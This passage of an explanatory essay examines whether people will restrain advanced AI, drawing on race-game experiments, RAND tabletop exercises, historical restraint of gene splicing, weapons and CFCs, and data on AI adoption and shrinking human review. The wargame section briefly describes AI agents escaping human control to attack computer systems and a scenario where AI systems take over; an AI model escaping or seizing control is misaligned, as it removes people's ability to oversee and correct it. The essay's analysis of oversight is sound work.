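The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. This looks like retaliation or self-defence, but the researchers found the pattern only after their planned comparisons had failed. It was also weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others.

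The evidence that people took more risks when they were behind is weaker still, although the paper's title emphasises this finding. The effect appeared clearly only after rounds in which both players had chosen the safe option, and only in some versions of the analysis. It modestly supports the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that weaker teams will cut safety the most.

The players could not talk to each other, make agreements or punish anyone, so the experiment does not show whether any of these would have made the race safer. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next. It would also be useful to test a disaster that hits every player, because a reckless winner in their game ruined only themselves, while the main worry about AI is that a reckless developer could harm everybody.

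These percentages can't be used to estimate what AI companies will do. A student who loses €20 or an online worker who misses a £2 prize has little at stake and no shareholders, lawyers or employees to answer to. An executive might be more careful because there is much more to lose, or less careful because there is much more to gain. Comparisons between versions of the same game are more reliable, because the players and the stakes stay about the same while one condition changes.

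### Officials and experts play out a crisis

Tabletop exercises use people with more relevant experience. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to build advanced AI, teams usually represent governments, such as the US and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours, and its creators have found in-person games more instructive than the online version.

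*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, and so did difficulties in maintaining them. Races made the simulated world less stable, and unexpected crises could change its course dramatically. The facilitators' experience is good evidence that players can reach an agreement and then struggle to keep it, but we can't reliably infer from it how often real governments would do either, because the designers decided what the teams could do and which crises they might face.

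RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs shorter exercises on a larger scale. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported in October 2025 that it had held 52 two-hour sessions in the past year, each based on one of nine crises. The players, who included policymakers, technologists and industry leaders, acted as senior American officials advising the president on how to respond.

One crisis, "Two Moonshots", bears directly on whether a government would slow AI down. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has already reached it and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs, in which players often recommended investing more money and relaxing energy regulations so that American companies could move faster.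 Some suggested giving the companies access to classified data.

Others wanted an understanding with China, even if the US gave up some of its advantage to get one. The two camps disagreed mostly about which danger was greater. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up part of the lead. Players also favoured a more aggressive response if they believed that whoever reached general intelligence first would gain a lasting advantage.

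The players could not be sure about any of this, and they discussed whether to believe the claims about China's timetable and the company's breakthrough. Participants in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were similarly unsure about the danger, but these players were also unsure about the prize.

The scenario pushes players towards speed, since it begins with news that a rival is racing. Other RAND exercises begin with a disaster. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. In another exercise, which RAND ran four times, AI agents that have escaped human control attack computer systems around the world. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on that exercise finds that players needed to know who or what was behind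 the attack before they could shape an international response. Governments may therefore be slow to restrain AI, even after a severe warning shot, if they suspect one another of causing it.

The roles that organisers assign can affect the outcome of a game as much as the crisis does. In one tabletop exercise on AI, the organisers made the American government unusually competent and worried about losing control of AI. It led an international pause, and humans stayed in charge. In a variant, they gave these qualities to China instead, and AI systems took over. China was behind in computing power, so it had little to offer an American government that expected to win. In the original exercise, the US was in a much stronger position to propose a pause, because China preferred almost any share of the future to losing the race.

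Each version was run only once, and the Chinese team might have got a deal by bargaining harder. The first run also can't show that an American government would want a pause, because the organisers wrote that wish into the role. But the results suggest a condition worth testing, that the leading country has to be the one that wants to stop.

Experts playing officials know that nobody will lose an election or a job over what they recommend, and a two-hour meeting leaves out months of lobbying. Some may be bolder than they would be in office, and others may choose whatever makes a good story. Organisers could still learn more about causes by changing one thing at a time, as laboratory researchers do. For example, they could tell half the groups playing "Two Moonshots" that American inspectors can reliably check China's data centres, and change nothing else. If those groups chose an agreement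 much more often, that would be evidence that verification matters, even if officials in a real crisis chose agreements far less often than either set of players.

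## Earlier technologies that were held back, and some that were not

Scientists, companies and governments, with far more at stake than players in a laboratory game, have often held back dangerous technologies, sometimes for decades. But the clearest successes involved technologies that had good substitutes or gave little advantage to anyone who went ahead alone, and neither is probably true of very capable AI.

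### Is technology inevitable?

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further and argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, so the conclusion suits their business.

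Much of their evidence comes from inventions that different people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the US and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. They also list controls that failed. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

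The double inventions are good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely stops a technology from being developed. They are weaker evidence of what happens when many people think a technology is dangerous, since nobody was trying to stop aluminium. The failed controls are more relevant, but Barnett and colleagues accept that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. That is a large concession if the question is how people will deploy AI. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can also choose which technologies to develop first.

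Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, fracking and genetically modified food. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Useful technologies can also be delayed when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was then killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

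Grace's research group has examined three cases more closely, in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*:

- Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
- American safety rules have made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build.
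- Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by slower methods.

Part of the explanation is that regulators take the blame when they approve something harmful, and seldom when they delay something good.

AI Impacts also gives the best reason to doubt these examples: it's unclear who would have collected the money. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone, and a drug company would not have earned trillions by finishing a month earlier, so perhaps nobody gave up a fortune by holding back. An AI company can charge customers for what its model does, so it is more tempted to go ahead.

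### Scientists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another, making recombinant DNA. Some feared the technique might turn a harmless gut bacterium into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments until they could assess the danger. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that the moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists disliked it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

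The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued such rules in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the most dangerous experiments required airlocks and a shower on the way out. Some required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made these rules law. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold grants, and that private companies followed the rules voluntarily.

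Scientists racing to publish had the most to gain from breaking the rules, and their rivals were well placed to suspect them. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that a University of California group admitted violating the rules in its work on the rat insulin gene. Other researchers were asking how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard team was taking much longer on similar experiments.

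Gene splicing then came into very wide use. The early patents alone had more than 200 licensees and earned over $100 million in royalties, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. Officials relaxed the rules as the dangers turned out to be small, and *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that most such experiments were by then unregulated. The case shows that competitors can wait for some months while they assess a danger, but it gives no reason to think they would have abandoned the technology for good.

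The scientists also had no shareholders to persuade, since Genentech, the pioneering gene-splicing company, was founded only in 1976. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well in later disputes, partly because economic self-interest now played a larger role in them.

The US government had similar power over virus research through its funding. In 2011 two laboratories revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House halted new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The halt initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. In December 2017 NIH replaced the halt with case-by-case review.

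Few companies stood to lose much from that pause, and anyone with private or foreign money could legally continue the research. NIH could look for breaches in grant applications and published papers, but it was not always clear what counted as a breach. Officials and critics later argued over whether the pause covered coronavirus experiments that NIH had funded in Wuhan.

### Cloned and edited children

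Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Nearly 30 years later there is no confirmed birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but the US has no federal ban and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it is not binding. Grace takes this as evidence that countries can avoid a valuable technology without a treaty. Barnett and colleagues reply that a country would wait decades for any advantage from cloning, so one generation of restraint proves little. Demand is also low, because infertile couples have other treatments and cloned animals often die before or soon after birth. Law and professional norms have probably helped, but the incentive to clone humans was weak.

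At least one scientist found embryo editing more tempting. When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical, biologists called for restraint much as they had in 1974. *Trust in Science* describes the same sequence of private discussions, a published appeal and a larger conference. In November 2018 a journalist found that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had registered a trial of edited embryos. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered in the hope of protecting them from HIV. A third edited child followed. Doctors already had safe ways to stop a father passing on the virus, so the children had little to gain. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

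He Jiankui could break the norm easily because editing an embryo requires only a modest laboratory and a willing clinic. His breach became public partly because he wanted recognition, whereas a company that deploys a dangerous AI internally may have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### Weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

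In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Yet Imperiale and Casadevall find no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The treaty may deserve some credit, but germs are also hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, and nuclear powers had another deterrent.

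*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares this verification problem to the one posed by military AI. The Soviet case is the most worrying precedent for an AI treaty without inspections, because a government can use an AI system to plan operations or break codes without launching an attack that anyone would notice.

Nuclear weapons gave their owners much more power, and the great powers refused to do without them. In 1946 the US proposed international control under the Baruch Plan, but it would have kept its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat this as a warning that rivals are unlikely to accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead.

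Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, estimates that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. For some governments, an American promise of protection was a partial substitute for having their own weapons. The limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked better than Barnett and colleagues' argument suggests, although they are right that many countries wanted such a powerful weapon.

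The great powers found it easier to give up testing. In 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. France and China did not join, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980. A 1996 treaty banning all tests has never come into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country to announce a test between 1999 and 2025, after more than 2,000 tests worldwide in the decades before. By then the older nuclear powers could rely on computer simulations and past results.

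Nuclear inspectors also improved with practice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that, for each of three types of treaty, the strongest widely used inspection system has had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems had some. But good inspections do not make governments want to keep a treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

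### Saving the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later to end it. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

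DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, made about a quarter of the world's supply and at first resisted regulation. It came to support international limits once it expected to sell substitutes, which would be hard to sell while competitors offered cheaper CFCs. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, and a fund helped poorer members switch to substitutes.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Emissions can be detected in the air even when a factory hides its records, and measurements in South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

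### Which conditions AI meets

The table gives rough judgements about four conditions that recur in these cases, along with the main source of restraint.

| Technology | Main restraint | Good substitutes? | Few able to make it? | Breaches easy to see? | Little gain from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Professional norm, then funding rules | No | Yes, in 1974 | Partly | No |
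| Risky virus experiments | Funding rules | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cloned children | Low demand, norms, national laws | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Edited embryos | Norms, national laws | Usually | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Treaty, doubtful military value | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaty, cost, allies' protection | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Nuclear tests | Treaties, low demand | Yes, by the 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes, for experienced powers |
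| CFCs | Treaty | Yes, by the late 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CFCs and nuclear tests, which meet all four, are also the cases where governments almost ended something that had been common.

AI best fits the condition of few producers, at least for now. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize) points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of these chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no country could easily prove that it had deleted every copy. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. So although few organisations can make the newest model, many will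 soon be able to match it. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare controls before anyone trains a dangerous model.

AI has partial substitutes. Grace thinks narrower systems could bring many of the medical benefits people want from more general ones. Barnett and colleagues answer that tools which assist people will lose to systems that replace them, because a thousand cleaning robots can work without human cleaners. Both could be right about different users. A hospital can manage with an older model, but an air force may feel it needs the newest one if its enemy has it.

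A ban on releasing an AI would probably be easier to monitor than a ban on training one. Everyone can see a public release, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Governments would also need to agree on what they were forbidding. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions that help arms control succeed, but AI abilities improve gradually, so a clear line may be hard to draw.

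Modest value is the condition AI most clearly fails, since AI could quickly bring large commercial and military gains. Grace replies that this assumes the owner survives to enjoy them. If a machine would probably kill everyone, building it is no more tempting than eating sand, and people need only understand the danger to refrain from building it. But someone who thinks the risk is tiny, as the 2023 skeptics did, would see a very valuable product. The history of earlier technologies can't show which side is right about the risk.

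In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) rates AI as less favourable to control than successful cases of nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on most of eight dimensions. These are one author's qualitative ratings, but Maas, who is more hopeful about restraint, also thinks AI lacks many of the features that made weapons bans possible.

AI Impacts expects social norms to carry over best to AI. A norm can stop a company from even proposing to build a reactor without permission, and AI developers could come to see unauthorised training in the same way. But norms against a whole line of research seem to work best in small, young fields. After a prominent climate journal's editor broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI, by contrast, already has a huge workforce. Limits on deployment also gave nuclear engineers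 fewer chances to learn how to build cheaper plants, but an AI company may be able to keep improving its models through internal use.

Even a norm that nearly everyone respected might not be enough for AI, because a single breach might harm everyone, whereas He Jiankui's breach affected three children.

### What the list of cases leaves out

None of this shows how often restraint works, because nobody has a list of every dangerous and tempting technology to compare these cases against. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks specifically for technologies that people resisted, and finds them by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier writing. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases and a longer set of merely plausible ones, including CFCs. Maas has collected about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis.

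The count of technologies that were held back could be too low or too high. Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that people remember the weapons that armies built and forget the ones that engineers only proposed, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. But some abandoned projects were just bad ideas. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. That may reflect moral restraint, or the military may have had no use for a weapon that could destroy a continent. Maas also attributes the early decline of electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

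A technology can also be wrongly counted as held back because work on it is secret or because the restraint does not last. In 1978 a historian could have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although it was secretly developing them. Human cloning counts as a successful case of restraint today but might not in 2050.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, not about material facts. Each side does seem to see its existing beliefs confirmed by the same cases. A fairer test would start with technologies that experts had called both dangerous and valuable in, say, 1970, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow all of them to the present.

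## How fast people and organisations are handing work to AI

Many experts call AI both dangerous and valuable, and researchers can track its spread as it happens. In October 2026 about a quarter of American businesses told the government that they had recently used AI, and the figure is well above half in some other counts. Most of these businesses use it to help people with a few tasks, but some people and organisations now let AI spend money, prescribe medicine or help choose military targets.

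### Counting the users

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share answering yes stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives a figure of 24.6% by early October.

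Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, depending on whom researchers ask and how they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a supplement to the Census survey. It counts every firm equally in one set of results and gives more weight to firms with more employees in the other. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The payments company Ramp's index, described in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), tracks which of its business customers pay an AI company. Britain's Office for National Statistics compares several such measures from Britain and the United States. The table gives the American figures.

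| What the researchers counted | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in at least one business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Firms using any AI technology, according to their executives | Published early 2026 | 78% | ONS |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Early 2026 | 43% | ONS |
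| Ramp's customers that pay for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
| Firms using AI in any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |

None of these figures measures adoption exactly. A firm with 10,000 employees counts as a user even if only its marketing department uses AI, so the 32% does not mean that 32% of workers use it. Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than most firms, which would inflate its index, but the index also misses free tools and AI features inside other products.

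Part of the reported rise in AI use among large American firms may come from a change in the survey question. In September 2025, about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI in "producing goods or services". In November the Census Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead, and by February about 30% of these firms said yes (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Only the later rise, to 40.7% in October, is clearly growth. The Bureau has since changed the question again, because an executive order now requires it to ask about "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses then said they did not know whether they used it, but nobody has established that the new name caused the confusion.

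British firms have adopted AI quickly, but few say they use it extensively. The ONS found that, among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. Only 10% of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. The survey question about how extensively firms use AI is new, and large firms were often unsure of the answer.

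British employees also seem to be adopting AI faster than their employers, since 55% of them use it for work or education. That figure includes the self-employed and people who use AI to study, but some employees are probably using tools that their firms never adopted. Bonney and colleagues found the same thing in some American firms, so a manager's decision against AI may not stop staff from using it.

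### Helping with a task or taking it over

In most workplaces, AI still assists people. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of American firms that use AI use it to augment workers' tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Similarly, in June 2025, 35% of American adults reported household use of AI to find information, but only 4.5% reported using it instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026).

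These surveys are weak evidence of delegation, because a worker who gets "help" with a report may rewrite every line or send it without reading it. AI developers' records of how customers use their models are better evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people gave its Claude models a whole task, with little discussion, had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77% of use was classed as automation. These figures are more than a year old and cover one company's customers, many of them programmers. They also do not record what people did with the answers, so they overstate delegation somewhat.

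Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. The paper reports how often users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, let it take every action without asking for approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which works as long as they notice it in time. The engineers at the bank that uses Larch made a similar change, from making repairs themselves to reading about them in the morning.

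Official British figures also cover whether businesses check AI's outputs. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes a telephone survey of 3,503 businesses between January and April. Saxton's *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, while the share of those users who checked its outputs fell from 84% to 81%. The fall may be only sampling error, but even if checking habits had not changed, unchecked use would have doubled with adoption. On these figures, businesses that use AI without reporting any checks rose from about 2.6% of all businesses to about 6%.

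### The falling price

Prices explain much of the incentive to hand work to AI. Writing for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they report that this price has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

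The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. An economist commenting on Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall. Even at the lowest of these rates, AI would become much cheaper within a few years.

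As AI gets cheaper and faster, human review takes up a growing share of the cost and time of a task. Suppose it costs $1 to have an AI write a piece of software and $10 to have an engineer spend ten minutes checking it. If the AI's price falls 13-fold, the total falls only from $11 to about $10.08. The firm can then save almost nothing more unless it cuts back on checking.

So cheaper AI gives firms a reason to adopt it and then a reason to stop supervising it. Whether they should stop depends on how much unnoticed mistakes would cost. If one piece of software in 100 has a $5,000 fault that the engineer would catch, the $10 check saves $50 on average and the firm should keep it. If only one in 1,000 has such a fault, the check saves $5 on average, which is less than it costs. As AI becomes more reliable, a sensible firm will check less, even though the remaining faults may be serious.

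### Purchases, prescriptions and military targets

With personal agents, ordinary consumers face this choice too. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Meta's competing agent, Muse, started even faster. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada, about one in 40, set up accounts in a month and a half.

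Many of those people may only ask Muse questions, so having an account doesn't mean they delegate work to it. But the companies are selling delegation, and each user decides alone how much to hand over. Letting an agent reorder coffee risks a few dollars, while connecting a work email account also exposes colleagues and customers, who have no say in the decision.

Doctors and regulators in Utah have been more careful. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how the supervision loosens:

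- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild. That matters because 100 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If the physician found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would be acceptable for acne cream but far too high for heart medication. Utah has shown that a government can both permit and limit delegation, but the plan also treats close human review as a temporary burden.

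The most serious case is Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help military staff find and select targets. After the US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

People still dispute what part AI played in their deaths. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not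 know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Both sides could be partly right. If an old database still listed the school as a military site, the software may have worked as designed and people may have trusted its output too readily. Even if Amodei is right about the final decision, we don't know how carefully anyone made it. At a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, twenty officers working around the clock would have had less than half an hour for each. Staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war, and nobody has published how many people reviewed them, so these figures only illustrate how speed can reduce a human decision to a formality.

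### Why adoption is not faster

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction forecasts, also argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly where errors can do serious harm. Their example is a tool meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Hospitals learn from failures like this to test a tool on their own patients first, which takes time even if the next model is more capable.

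Access also doesn't guarantee use. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that had Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor built in. Students seldom used the tutor, though a count of schools with AI would have included all 18. The gains in learning were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor.

Businesses mostly report ordinary obstacles to adopting AI. Earlier ONS research found that the most common were working out what to use it for, its cost and a lack of expertise. In June 2026, about 18% of British businesses with 100 to 249 employees said a lack of expertise had delayed them, while fewer cited regulation or employees' concerns. Many other businesses don't want AI, at least for now. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports a Statistics Canada survey in which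 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use it.

Some of them may be judging the technology correctly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including the two strongest, on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the organisation's standard for an employee. A model can solve a famous mathematical problem and still be a poor replacement for an office worker who has to remember a client's earlier requests.

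Firms also have reason to worry about liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. A firm without insurance has to pay for its AI's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to have an engineer check the AI's work.

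This friction supports the skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study who expected AI to spread slowly, but it gives much less support to the idea that society will choose to hold back. These businesses went without AI because they saw no use for it or lacked staff who understood it, and those obstacles will shrink as prices fall and workers learn. Few avoided it because they thought it threatened anyone outside the firm. American firms have also been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% planned in early 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with those plans.

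Maven is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because few errors do more harm than bombing a school. Their argument can partly explain it, since the Pentagon began the project in 2017 and took nearly nine years to reach this scale. But the armed forces benefited from the speed, while the children in Minab suffered from the error. Air Canada, by contrast, had to pay for its own chatbot's mistake. Organisations probably adopt AI slowly when they bear the consequences of its errors, and may adopt it much faster when someone else does.

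### What the forecasters expected

In the 2022 tournament, some teams thought giving AI critical roles would look too risky, while others expected people to do it because it was efficient.

So far the evidence supports the second group on whether AI gets such roles at all. An army used it to help select targets in a major war within four years of ChatGPT's release, and a state government has let it prescribe. The first group can fairly reply that humans remain in the loop in both cases, and that nobody has reported a government giving AI control over nuclear weapons, the example several teams argued about. But "in the loop" can mean that a physician approves every prescription or only reads a sample once a week, and the Utah plan moves from the first to the second within 500 patients.

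These cases are also a small and biased sample. Newspapers report on the hospital that lets an AI prescribe, but not on the hundreds that considered it and declined. The national surveys don't have this bias, and they show mostly light use under some human supervision, which is closer to what the first group expected.

Neither kind of evidence can settle what people would do with a system they believed to be dangerous. Someone who lets Muse buy groceries presumably thinks the worst outcome is a wrong order. The British firms that stopped checking outputs, if they did stop, may have found that the outputs were good. Utah's regulators chose acne because little can go wrong. The 2023 skeptics predicted that people would refuse to hand over control once they saw a serious threat, so everyday use of AI by people who see no threat does not disprove their prediction.

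Still, present use can affect that later choice. A firm that has dismissed its reviewers will find it expensive to hire them back, and an army that plans its wars around a thousand targets a day will not easily return to a hundred. The Pentagon's response to Minab could show whether a disaster will make an organisation give up something it depends on. Some companies that build frontier models have already faced a more direct test, when they had to decide what to do with a model their own staff considered dangerous.

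## When AI companies release, delay or withhold a model

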